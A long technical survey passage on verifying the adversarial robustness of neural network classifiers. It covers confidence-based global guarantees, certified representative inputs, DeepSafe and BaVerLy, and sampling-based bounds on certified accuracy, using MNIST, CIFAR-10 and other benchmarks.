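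For an attacker who blackens a small square at the centre of an MNIST image, VHAGaR computed the exact margin above which an image that the network classifies as a 2 can't become a 3. The required margin can depend strongly on the target class. In another result, for a 5-by-5 square, a margin above 2 was enough to stop a 5 from becoming a 4, but stopping it from becoming a 0 took a margin above 13. A guarantee that a 5 can't become any other digit has to use the largest such threshold.

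The table below gives some of the results, averaged over pairs of classes. Margins are percentages of the highest margin any input can produce, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. A range means that the solver's lower and upper bounds hadn't met.

| Images | Neurons | Permitted change | Smallest sufficient margin | Highest margin in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
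| MNIST | 100 | Every pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| MNIST | 550 | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| MNIST | 550 | Every pixel by up to 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| MNIST | 2,077 | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| MNIST | 2,077 | Black 5-by-5 square in a corner | 2% | 42% |
| MNIST | 2,077 | Shift of 1 to 3 pixels along each axis | 99% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 664 | Any change within a 9-by-9 patch | 51–62% | 43% |

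For the black corner square, even a small margin is enough to guarantee robustness. In four of the other rows, the sufficient margin is higher than that of the most confident image in the dataset, so on these averages the theorem, though true, applies to none of the dataset's images. Across all the tests, the proved threshold averaged 90% of the highest margin in the dataset, or 69% without rotations and shifts.

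### TwoSafe and the difference between two runs

Athavale and colleagues' 2026 verifier, TwoSafe, passes three linked zonotopes through the layers instead of encoding the network exactly. Two of the zonotopes represent the two runs of the network, and the third represents the difference between them.

The difficult part is describing all pairs of nearby inputs at the start. If the two inputs vary independently between 0 and 1, the description includes pairs that are 1 apart. If the second input is the first plus a change of up to 0.1, it can leave the permitted range and reach 1.1. The team's solution, which they call a differential halo zonotope, gives the two inputs a large shared part and a small private part each. For a range of 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes

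x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c can each be anything from −1 to 1. The shared term cancels in the difference, which is 0.05b − 0.05c and so never exceeds 0.1. The formulas also reach every permitted pair. For example, a = −1, b = −1 and c = 1 give the pair 0 and 0.1. The team checked the general version of this claim with the proof assistant Isabelle.

At the last layer, TwoSafe takes each pair of different classes, say j and k, and sets up a linear program, an optimization problem with only linear constraints. It asks whether the zonotopes contain a pair of outputs for which

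- j leads every other class by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)) in the first run;
- k leads every other class in the second run, by the same amount for the symmetric property or by any amount for the asymmetric one;
- the two outputs are consistent with the zonotope for their difference.

If no pair of classes has a solution, TwoSafe has proved the property. If there is a solution, TwoSafe runs the network on the corresponding inputs to check whether they are a real counterexample. If they are not, it splits the zonotopes and repeats the calculation on the smaller pieces.

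In 2024, Athavale and colleagues used the verifier Marabou on two copies of the network. Marabou accepts only piecewise-linear functions, so they replaced softmax with an approximation. With three classes, the approximation could misstate the confidence by about 0.17, and the error grew with the number of classes. Their networks had up to 50 neurons.

TwoSafe handled a network with 500 hidden units and another with six layers of 50 units each. The next table gives the lowest τ at which Athavale and colleagues proved each property within two hours. The lowest value they tried was 0.6.

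| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | ε (ℓ∞) | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: who will pass the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LHC: particle types at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu: aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| HAR: human activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

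The Law, LHC and HAR proofs cover the entire normalized input space. Each HAR input runs from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is 1/200 of its range. At that ε, proving the symmetric property for τ = 0.9 took about 11 seconds, but the attempt to prove the asymmetric property timed out.

Size alone doesn't explain which networks are hard to verify. HAR was the widest network but one of the easiest to verify, and TwoSafe proved all its HAR results without splitting. HAR's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which makes verification easier. The symmetric proof for ACAS Xu at τ = 0.6 took 168,798 splits and nearly two hours, even though it covered far less than the whole input space, with three of the five inputs limited to ranges of 0.08 or less.

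Both tools remain far below the scale of the verifiers for single inputs described earlier.

### When a threshold excludes every input

A network that is never confident satisfies the confidence-based definition automatically. Suppose the inputs to the two-class model with scores x and 0 lie between −10 and 10, and a developer divides both scores by 10. Every prediction stays the same, but the model's confidence now reaches 0.75 only when |x| is at least about 11. No input is that large, so the model counts as "robust above 0.75" for any ε.

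A threshold of 0.75 therefore has no fixed meaning. The useful figure is the share of realistic inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds it, which serves the same purpose as the abstention rate of a model that can abstain.

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues acknowledged that low-confidence networks can be safe in this empty sense. They argued that an accurate network with low confidence is still undesirable, because a well-calibrated model's confidence should match its accuracy. Calibration is a reasonable requirement, but a proof of robustness doesn't show that a network meets it.

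One of their own results shows how such a guarantee can be empty. They trained a small network to rate credit applicants and concluded that it was robust at all input distances when its confidence was at least 0.75. If the allowed distance is large enough for any input to become any other, robustness at a single input with a confidence above 0.75 would mean that the network gives every input the same answer. But they had found pairs of inputs with different answers at lower thresholds. So if the conclusion holds for all distances, no input can have a confidence above 0.75.

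They also reported that their networks for predicting income and bar exam results were robust for confidence values above 0.5. Both networks choose between two classes, so every input off the boundary has a confidence above 0.5. A guarantee that held down to 0.5 would make a network locally robust everywhere, which the boundary proof rules out unless the numerical inputs never change the answer. Before relying on such a result, a developer should check how often the network gives each answer and how confident it is on real data.

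TwoSafe includes a limited check of this kind, which searches for at least one input whose confidence exceeds the threshold. It found one for every network except ACAS Xu, whose guarantee may therefore cover no inputs. For the other networks, the guarantee covers at least one input, but the check doesn't show how many real inputs it covers. If 5% of sensor readings get a confidence above 0.99, the asymmetric HAR proof at ε = 0.01 covers only that 5%.

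### Confident answers near the boundary and on noise

The approach assumes that networks are unsure near the boundary. In a two-class network with continuous scores, this is true on the boundary itself, where the scores are tied and the confidence is 0.5. But nothing limits how steeply the confidence rises on either side. If the scores in the example were 1,000x and 0, the confidence would reach 0.75 at a distance of 0.0011 from the boundary.

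TwoSafe found two inputs that the HAR network assigns to different activities, each with a confidence above 0.6, although the inputs differ by at most 0.01 in each sensor value. This counterexample violates even the symmetric property.

A change in a categorical input can have a larger effect. The 2024 definition also covers fairness when x′ is allowed to differ from x in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity. For a network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, Athavale and colleagues found a pair of inputs that differed in ethnicity and received different predictions, one with a confidence of 0.969. They could prove fairness only for confidence above 0.999.

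Confidence is also a poor sign that an input resembles real data. For the MNIST network with 550 neurons and ε = 0.1, no dataset image had a margin above 30% of the maximum, on average over the pairs of classes. VHAGaR found vulnerable inputs with margins of 49%, so these can't be dataset images.

Among 70,000 dataset images, the highest margin at which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found a vulnerable image was 18%. Digits with margins between 18% and 30% may all be robust, but a guarantee based only on the margin can't cover them, because it must also hold for inputs that don't look like digits, which are vulnerable at 49%.

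As with inputs at the boundary, whether these should count depends on what the attacker can submit. A proof over the whole space needs no assumption about where inputs come from. But if the original inputs are always photographs from a fixed camera, the proof requires a high threshold to cover inputs that never occur.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that their property could in theory apply only to meaningful images, but this would require a formal description of those images, which generally doesn't exist. Li and colleagues use probabilistic programs to describe the meaningful inputs, and accept a statistical guarantee instead of a strict proof.

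## Can certified representative inputs cover a whole class?

Tools that prove robustness for every input a network classifies confidently work only on small networks. Verifiers for single inputs work on much larger ones, so a developer might try to cover a class by certifying representative inputs, chosen so that every other input in the class lies close to one of them. How well this works depends on how far from its input each certificate holds and how spread out the class is.

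### The transfer rule

Suppose a classifier has a certificate of radius r at an input x, and another input x′ lies at a distance d from x. If d is less than r, the classifier gives x′ the same answer as x and is locally robust at x′ within a distance of r − d. If d is r or more, the certificate does not guarantee any radius at x′.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Take any point y that is closer to x′ than r − d. Then

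‖y − x‖ ≤ ‖y − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ < (r − d) + d = r.

So y and x′ both lie inside the certified ball around x, and both get the answer F(x). Cullen and colleagues state this rule as a lemma and use it to enlarge smoothing certificates.

In the toy classifier with its boundary at 0.6946, a certificate at 1.0 can have a radius of about 0.305. That certificate also guarantees a radius of about 0.205 at 0.9 and 0.005 at 0.7. A certificate at 0.7 has a radius of only 0.005 and guarantees nothing at 1.0, although 1.0 is much further from the boundary, so an input outside every certified ball may still be robust.

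A representative needs a certified radius of at least ε + d to guarantee robustness at ε for an input at distance d from it. Many benchmarks only check whether each input is robust at one fixed ε. A certificate of radius ε guarantees robustness at ε only for the representative itself.

### How many representatives would it take?

An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. In ℓ∞, a ball of radius 0.1 is a box 0.2 wide in every dimension. Five boxes fit along each axis, so covering all possible images takes 5^784 boxes, or about 10^548. No arrangement can use fewer, because each box contains at most one part in 5^784 of the volume. The guaranteed radius also falls to zero at the edge of each box. For every image to have a guaranteed radius of 0.05, each must lie within 0.05 of a representative, which takes 10^784 representatives. In ℓ2, even balls of radius 1 have so little volume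 that covering all possible images takes more than 10^653 of them.

Cullen and colleagues ran into this problem around a single input. They could enlarge its certificate with balls around two neighbours, but to enlarge it further they would have had to enclose the whole surface where those two balls meet. The number of balls needed to do that grows exponentially with the dimension.

These counts are unfair to the idea in one respect, because nearly all of the cube is noise that nobody would call a digit. Real digits vary in a limited number of ways, such as slant and stroke width. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a surface with k dimensions inside the much larger input space. For a flat patch with sides of length L, they place representatives on a grid so that no point of the patch is further than a distance c from one of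 them. In ℓ2 this takes about

(√k · L / 2c)^k

representatives. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula. With L = 1 and c = 0.1, it gives 50 representatives for two dimensions, about 175,000 for five and about 10¹² for ten. The idea is therefore practical only if a class varies in very few ways or the certified radii are large.

But an attacker can move an input off the patch. Suppose the patch has ten dimensions, the images have 784 pixels, and a developer places balls on the grid so that they just cover the patch. These balls contain every unaltered input. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, however, they fill at most about three billionths of the volume within one ball radius of the patch, so they miss almost all the altered inputs there.

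The remedy is to use certificates with a radius r larger than ε. These are sufficient if every input lies within r − ε of a representative, which agrees with the transfer rule. If the data lie on a flat patch, the representatives can be farther away. Away from the patch's edges, an altered input lies at most ε directly above some point of the patch. If that point is within √(r² − ε²) of a representative, then by Pythagoras the altered input is within r of the same representative. With r = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the allowed distance rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which reduces the number of representatives needed in ten dimensions by a factor of about a thousand.

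### Testing coverage on held-out inputs

Nobody knows the exact shape of the set of all digits, but a developer can test coverage on held-out inputs, which played no part in choosing the representatives:

1. Certify each representative with the largest radius the verifier can prove.
2. For each held-out input of the class, compute r − d for every representative and keep the largest result.
3. Report the share of held-out inputs for which this result is positive, and the share for which it is at least ε.

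The first share is the fraction of inputs whose answer a certificate already guarantees, and the second is the fraction that are provably robust at ε. Both are estimates for future inputs, subject to sampling error.

For MNIST in ℓ∞, published distances imply that both shares would be zero or nearly zero. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured the distance from every MNIST test image to its closest neighbour. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, and most images were much further from their neighbours. Their main tests verified MNIST networks at ε between 0.03 and 0.1. A certificate for one test image at those radii, or even at 0.3, a common attack size for MNIST, would cover none of the other 9,999.

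The ℓ∞ norm is poorly suited to covering a class with certified inputs, because moving a pen stroke by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which puts two nearly identical digits almost 1 apart. Better verifiers could not close such a gap. An image whose values are all 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image, so two images that the model classifies differently cannot both have certificates of radius 0.5.

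*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that the closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the usual ε of 8/255. A classifier could therefore in principle be robust out to almost 0.106 around every training picture, which gives a sense of how much larger certificates could become. The distance between classes doesn't show whether new pictures of frogs fall that close to the training pictures of frogs.

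### Does robustness really fade with distance?

The transfer rule gives only a minimum, so x′ could be more robust than r − d. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, show that robustness can fall quickly in practice. They took an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3 and changed the black background of the test digits to dark grey (0.1), leaving pure white unchanged. This moves a digit by 0.1, so if the original is robust up to 0.3, the rule guarantees 0.2 for the grey version.

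The network classified 98.5% of the grey versions correctly. Attacks limited to 0.27 succeeded on 82.5% of those, whereas attacks limited to 0.3 succeeded on only 9.7% of the originals. With a background of 0.3, the rule guarantees nothing, and attacks limited to 0.21 succeeded on 99.95%. A person would recognise all of these digits. Zhang and colleagues report very similar results for networks trained with certified defences.

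Zhang and colleagues also compared images by their features instead of their pixels, measuring the distance between them in the activations of a network's later layers. Test images far from their five nearest training images tended to be easier to attack, on MNIST, on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10. But cutting the contrast of the digits to 70% barely changed these distances, even though attacks limited to 0.21 succeeded on 82% of the altered digits. Closeness in features can suggest which inputs are likely to be robust, but the transfer rule needs closeness in the norm of the certificate.

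### DeepSafe

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, tried to find regions of the input space that deserve a single answer and then prove that the network gives it. Their method works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled inputs into as many groups as there are classes, using k-means, an algorithm that assigns each input to the nearest group centre.
2. Split any group with mixed labels, and repeat until all the inputs in each group have the same label.
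3. Draw a ball around the centre of each group, with the average distance of its members from the centre as the radius.
4. Use a complete verifier to check, for one rival class at a time, whether that class can outscore the group's label anywhere in the ball.

A successful proof certifies the group's centre, with a radius that comes from the data instead of a fixed ε. Checking one rival class at a time also allows partial results. For example, a verifier might prove that a network never mistakes a green traffic light for a red one in some region, even if it sometimes classifies it as yellow.

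The team applied this to one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, for which they had 2,662,704 labelled inputs. The algorithm produced 7,100 groups with more than one member and 146 with a single member. The team then ran the verifier on the 40 densest groups for up to 12 hours each. It proved 18 groups completely safe, ruled out some rival classes for nine others before time ran out, reached no result for three, and found adversarial examples in six. Experts on the system accepted the 18 proofs. They judged some of the adversarial examples valid, but called them border cases of little importance.

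These proofs cover unseen inputs, which a list of test results can't do. But they cover only eighteen groups, or 0.25% of the total, although dense groups may hold more than their share of the inputs. Checking all 7,100 larger groups with the same time limit could take almost ten years of computing, so a developer would have to spread the work over many machines.

The proofs also cover only part of each group. Each ball's radius is the average distance, so the group's outer members fall outside it. The team formed the groups with ℓ2 distances, but their verifier could handle only ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. In five dimensions, an ℓ1 ball has about 5% of the volume of an ℓ2 ball with the same radius.

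On MNIST, the method proved no region completely safe. The 60,000 training images formed 4,524 groups of two or more and 3,029 groups of one. A group of one has a radius of zero, so its image represents only itself. The team checked the ten densest groups and found adversarial examples in all of them. Verifiers and training methods have improved since 2017, and a more robust network might be proved safe in some of these regions. Still, the contrast fits the counting argument. Covering a five-dimensional cube takes 3,125 boxes of radius 0.1, but the number grows exponentially with dimension, and an image has hundreds of dimensions.

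The approach also assumes that every input in a ball truly belongs to the group's class. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that if the labelled data are unrepresentative, the network's answer can match the group's label and still be wrong for part of the ball.

### Global robustness over a finite set

Some researchers use "global robustness" for a claim about a finite set of inputs, which doesn't have to cover any others. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, compute lower and upper bounds on a network's robustness over a test dataset, against an attacker who can change only a limited number of entries in each input. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists both this kind of definition, as a profile of local robustness over several test inputs, and definitions that apply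 to all inputs. It concludes that the field still needs a precise definition.

Izza and Marques-Silva object that such a guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the finite set, and that nobody would need a model if those inputs were already known. This is a good objection to using the result to guarantee a deployed model. They add that DeepSafe has similar limitations. However, a DeepSafe region contains infinitely many untested inputs, so its proof extends beyond the data.

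A finite set of inputs can be more misleading for some claims than for others. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated the smallest sufficient margin from dataset images alone. VHAGaR's lower bound on that margin was on average 9.2 times higher than this estimate, partly because VHAGaR also searches inputs that look nothing like real images.

### Verifying many neighbourhoods together

Covering a class would take less computation if one proof could verify many neighbourhoods. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built BaVerLy, a verifier that does this for images in a given set. It groups images that activate similar neurons, analyses each neighbourhood separately up to a middle layer, and then analyses the group together. If the joint proof succeeds, every neighbourhood in the group is robust. If it fails, BaVerLy removes one suspect neighbourhood, checks it alone and continues with the rest.

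This was 2.3 times faster on average than checking images one by one. In the best case, for 100 images of the digit 1, the time fell from 24 hours to 6. The verdicts and the neighbourhoods they cover are the same as when images are checked one by one. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen say that a network may fail to be robust in neighbourhoods outside the set, and they recommend using such results to compare networks.

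A variant of BaVerLy enclosed the neighbourhoods of several similar images in one box in the input space, so a successful proof would also have covered every input between them. On 100 images of the digit 0 at ε = 0.05, this variant proved at most two neighbourhoods robust in ten hours, while ordinary BaVerLy proved 95 in under an hour and a half. The boxes were too large for the verifier, even when the images in them looked alike.

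Another method, shared certification, reuses proofs for new inputs. It stores sets of values at a middle layer for which the verifier has already proved the network's answer. For a new input, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer and stops if they fall inside a stored set. Each new input still needs its own calculation, and the largest speedup that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen cite is 1.21 times.

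### Prototypes, group centres and hard cases

A prototype is a typical example of its class, such as a neatly written 2. Verifiers are more likely to certify it than an untidy 2, because typical inputs tend to have large margins. In BaVerLy's tests on the digit 3, the images that passed in a group had higher margins than the ones it had to check alone, and at least half of the images checked alone were not robust. Certified prototypes therefore show that typical inputs in a class are robust, but the share of prototypes that pass is likely to overstate the share for the whole class.

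A group centre is the average of the group's members, and the average of fifty handwritten 2s is a blurred image rather than a digit someone wrote. Its certificate is still valid, and it may cover more real digits than a certificate at any one of them because the centre lies in the middle of the group. Counting the members within the certified radius is an easy way to check whether it covers any.

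Hard cases near the boundary are better for finding failures. Gopinath and colleagues suggest looking near the edges of their groups, where data are sparse and they expect a network to be less accurate. One adversarial example there disproves a claim that the whole class is robust. Certificates for hard cases are less useful for covering the class because their radii are small.

Certifying the hardest inputs doesn't prove that easier ones would pass if "hardest" means "lowest margin", because a larger margin doesn't always mean a greater distance from the decision boundary. The inference is valid for a network with a known Lipschitz constant K over the whole input space, but the proof then depends on K, and the choice of representatives adds nothing to it.

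### Classes that touch

No choice of representatives can guarantee an input more robustness than it has. Suppose x′ is at distance d from a representative x and at distance b from the nearest input with a different answer. A certified ball of radius r around x can't contain that other input, so the radius guaranteed at x′, r − d, can't exceed b. An input with b below ε therefore can't get a guarantee at ε from any representative. If a class's region touches another's, a strip about ε wide along the boundary stays uncovered, no matter how many certificates a developer adds.

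Allowing smaller radii near the boundary narrows the strip but doesn't remove it in general. An ℓ2 ball touches a flat boundary at only one point, so any finite number of balls leaves gaps along the boundary.

Real data can run into this limit even when the classes don't touch. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that the smallest ℓ2 distance between digits of different classes in a set of 10,000 MNIST images was 3.03. At ε = 1.58, which Leino and colleagues used for one of their MNIST networks, two certified inputs with different answers must be more than 3.16 apart, so no classifier can label both of those digits correctly and certify both. At ε = 0.3, the limit doesn't rule out certifying both. In a set of traffic signs, the closest pair from different classes was only 0.07 apart in ℓ∞, so no classifier can label every sign correctly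 and certify them all at any ε of 0.035 or more.

Some digit classes may have no gap between them. A 4 whose top gradually closes becomes a 9, and some people write digits in between. At a fixed ε, representatives can cover at most the part of a class that lies further than ε from the boundary. A random sample can estimate the share of everyday inputs that falls in that part, which depends on how often each kind of input occurs.

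## What do certificates on a random sample prove about the whole model?

A random sample shows how often a verifier can certify inputs from the same source, much as a poll of a thousand voters can predict an election with millions. The certificates still leave almost all of the input space unchecked, and nearly every new image in a class lies outside the certified balls.

### Certified accuracy as an estimate

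Suppose a developer draws 10,000 random inputs, and the model classifies 6,000 of them correctly with a certificate. The certified accuracy is 60%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

60% ± 1.96·√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or 60% ± 1 point.

The interval is for the probability that this model will correctly classify a new random input and this verifier will certify it. Mu and Lim (2025) note in *Get Global Guarantees* that people rarely treat certified accuracy as probabilistic, although it is an unbiased estimate of that probability.

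The share of inputs that are robust can be higher than the share certified. For the narrower CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition, between 66.04% and 72.62% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 2/255. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to about 65.1% to 73.5% for new images of the same kind. Most of that width comes from cases the verifier couldn't decide, so a larger sample would hardly narrow it.

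The formula doesn't work when the sample contains no failures, because it gives 0% ± 0. Mu and Lim recommend exact binomial calculations for rates near 0 or 1. If the failure mass is η, the chance that 10,000 independent inputs all pass is (1 − η)^10,000, which drops to 5% when η is about 0.03%. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 inputs can therefore put the failure mass below 0.03% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this limit is three divided by the sample size, so it is never zero. At 0.03%, a service that handles a million inputs a day could still receive 300 that violate the guarantee.

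Certified accuracy measured with smoothing needs a small correction, because each certificate has some chance of being false. If that chance is 0.1%, a test of 10,000 inputs should produce at most about ten false certificates, which would inflate certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

These intervals depend on four conditions:

- The model stays fixed. A retrained or compressed network is a new classifier and needs a new test.
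- The draws are independent. A hundred frames from one video are closer to one draw than to a hundred.
- Future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample.
- Nobody uses the results to select the model, the inputs or ε, and then quotes the same results as evidence.

A developer who compares several networks can easily break the last condition. If the developer computes separate 95% intervals for 20 networks on independent samples, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is 64%. The developer can divide the permitted error among the networks, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.03% to 0.06% when none of 10,000 inputs fails, or choose the best network and test it on a fresh sample.

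### Estimates for one class

A claim about one class is less precise because it uses fewer inputs. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 pictures per class, so a certified accuracy of 60% for cats has a margin of error of about ±3 points at 95% confidence. If none of the 1,000 cats fail, the true failure rate for cats is at most 0.3% at the same confidence. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, which widens the margin to about ±14 points and raises the limit on the failure rate to 5.8%. For the limit to hold for all 1,000 classes at once, it has to rise to about 18%.

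An average over classes can hide a complete failure in one of them. With ten equally common classes, a model can have a certified accuracy of 60% overall but 0% on one class and about 67% on each of the others. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) gives the example of a driving system that does well on average but is vulnerable on the class "human". It reports that classes differ in robustness even when the training set is balanced, and that adversarial training widens the differences.

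Certified error also differs between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) applied randomized smoothing to CIFAR-10 and found high certified error for cats and dogs but relatively low error for cars and ships.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared the classes in 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness. Each picture's score was the network's confidence in the true class minus its confidence in the most likely other class, and misclassified pictures scored zero. Cats had the lowest average score in 13 networks and dogs in the other four. Networks with higher overall scores also tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes.

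Shah and colleagues multiply the confidence gap by about 1.25 and treat the result as a certified ℓ2 radius. This formula doesn't hold for ordinary networks, because their confidence can rise steeply near the decision boundary. In the earlier example with scores of 1,000x and 0, the confidence gap at x = 0.01 is almost 1, so the formula gives a radius of about 1.25, roughly 125 times the actual distance to the boundary. The paper's scores show that these networks are less confident about cats, but they aren't certified accuracies.

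Some of the unevenness in smoothed models has a geometric cause. *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2022) describes earlier findings that smoothing shrinks bounded or convex class regions and expands the regions around them. For example, if a class fills a strip 0.6 wide and σ is 0.5, only 45% of the noisy copies of an input stay inside the strip, even when the input is at its centre. With two classes, the smoothed classifier therefore never predicts that class.

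Using less noise near narrow regions would help, but the noise level can't change quickly from one input to the next. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, for a CIFAR-10 picture whose leading class has a probability of 0.999, their method cannot certify anything against a neighbour whose noise level is more than about 5% lower.

### One sample for every confidence threshold

A developer who wants a failure rate close to zero usually has to limit the claim to some of the inputs, such as those the model classifies with high confidence. Strict proofs of these limited claims work only for small networks. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) used a random sample instead of a strict proof. For a confidence threshold τ and a radius r, they aim to show that few of the inputs classified with confidence at least τ are less than r away from an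 input the model classifies differently.

The method reduces each sampled input to two numbers, its radius and its confidence. The radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, as estimated by a verifier or an attack. Each input becomes a point in a plane, whether it has five entries or 150,528. For a given r and τ, the violations are the points with a radius below r and a confidence of at least τ, which all lie in one corner of the plane. If a large random sample has no point in that corner, then probably only a small fraction of all inputs from the same distribution fall there.

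For a single corner chosen in advance, this is the no-failure calculation again. About 53,000 inputs would limit its mass to 0.01%, with a 0.5% chance of error. But developers want to look at the sample before they choose r and τ, which would break the rule against selection after the fact. The sample must therefore hit every such corner with a mass of at least η at the same time. Blohm and colleagues show that a sample of s inputs does this, except with probability δ, if

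s ≥ (2 / (η·ln 2)) · (ln(1/δ) + 2·ln(2s)),

leaving out a correction that is negligible here. The proof, which they adapt from a textbook, compares the sample with an imaginary second one:

1. Draw a second sample of the same size. If the first sample missed a corner of mass η, the second would very probably have at least ηs/2 points in it.
2. Shuffle the two samples together and split them at random. The chance that all of those points land in the second half is at most 2^(−ηs/2).
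3. There are infinitely many corners, but they can divide the 2s points in at most (2s)² different ways. Multiply the chance from step 2 by that number.

For η = 0.0001 and s = 989,534, the chance in step 2 is about 1.3 in 10¹⁵. Step 3 multiplies it by about 3.9 trillion, which gives 0.5%. The sample is about 19 times as large as the one for a single corner, but the developer may choose any corner after seeing the data.

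The exponent 2 in step 3 is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of these corners, the largest number of points that they can separate in every possible way. They can't do this for three points, because any corner that contains the point with the largest radius and the point with the lowest confidence must also contain the third. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network, since none of these appears in the argument. However, a verifier takes longer per input on a larger network.

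A threshold that no input reaches has no violations, so Blohm and colleagues also require that at least a share p of all inputs reach the threshold. The failure rate among these inputs is then below η/p, which is 1% for η = 0.0001 and p = 0.01. To be sure of p despite sampling error, the method needs about 13,100 sampled inputs above the threshold, rather than the 9,900 that make up 1% of the sample.

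Each of the two steps may fail with probability 0.5%, so δ is 0.01 in total. With 99% confidence, the 1% bound holds for every pair of r and τ with no violations and enough confident inputs in the sample.

The developer can store the result as a table that gives, for each confidence level, the smallest radius among sampled inputs with at least that confidence. If the model is 95% confident about even one sampled picture right beside the decision boundary, the radius in the table is close to zero for every confidence level up to 95%.

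### How well the predictions held up

Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each run, they compared the predicted radii with results for 10,000 test images used in neither training nor sampling. In 211 runs, the failure rates on the test images were consistent with the guarantee at every confidence level it covered.

| How they measured the radius | Largest network | Sample | η | p | Bound | Consistent runs |
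|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 9.5 million parameters | 989,534 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 133 of 150 |
| Sound bounds | 1.7 million parameters | 31,635 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 5% | 78 of 80 |

The first row gives distances found by an attack, not certificates. A closer adversarial example than the one the attack finds may exist, so each distance is only an upper limit on the true radius. Those 150 runs can be used to predict what the same attack will find on new images. The 80 runs in the second row, all on MNIST networks, used bound propagation, which can understate a radius but not overstate it. A run on the larger of the two MNIST designs took about four hours.

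The samples also did not meet the theory's assumptions. Blohm and colleagues did not have enough new pictures, so they added random noise to a held-out fifth of the training set. For CIFAR-10, that fifth is 10,000 pictures, so the 989,534 samples are about 99 noisy copies of each. With only 10,000 independent pictures, the formula gives η = 0.72%. The bound for the most confident 1% of inputs would then be 72% instead of 1%, but for the more confident half it would be about 1.5%.

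Blohm and colleagues acknowledge that the noisy pictures only approximate the real distribution. They trace most of the 19 inconsistent runs to two groups of networks. In one group, five of the six inconsistent runs used the same held-out split. Outside the two groups, 5 of 180 runs (2.8%) were inconsistent, compared with the 1% that δ allows.

### When future inputs differ from the sample

Blohm and colleagues also calculate the effect of a future distribution that differs from the sampled one. They measure the difference by the total variation distance Λ, the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If one future input in 200 comes from a new source, Λ is at most 0.005.

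For plain certified accuracy, a shift of Λ matters little. The true share moves by at most Λ, so 60% could become 59.5%. For the failure rate among confident inputs, the bound becomes

(η + Λ) / (p − Λ).

The shift can add failures and reduce the number of confident inputs. The next table shows the effect for the two settings from the experiments and for a third in which at least 40% of inputs are confident.

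| Shift Λ | η = 0.0001, p = 0.01 | η = 0.0025, p = 0.05 | η = 0.0001, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 5.2% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.005 | No guarantee | 17% | 1.3% |

In the first column, a shift of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a shift of 0.005 raises it above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. This guarantee is fragile because it applies to only 1% of the inputs, and a new source that supplies 0.5% of all inputs could make up half of that group. A developer who expects the inputs to change should choose a threshold that a large share of inputs reach.

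The formula is pessimistic if Λ measures the difference between the images. A computer can easily tell noisy images from clean ones, so Λ between them is close to 1 and the formula gives no useful guarantee. But the proof uses only the pairs of radius and confidence, so Λ can be measured on the pairs instead. Two sets with no images in common can have nearly the same mix of pairs, and Blohm and colleagues prove that Λ for the pairs is never larger than Λ for the images. A developer can compare the pairs from a sample of real traffic with the original ones, although a shift as small as 0.001 would be hard to detect without a very large sample.

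### Random perturbations and chosen attacks

In certified accuracy, only the input is random, and the verifier covers every perturbation within ε. Other whole-model guarantees also treat the perturbation as random, or rely on a particular attack. A network that classifies every ordinary input correctly still has a certified accuracy of zero if every input has adversarial examples, even if they fill only a millionth of each input's neighbourhood.

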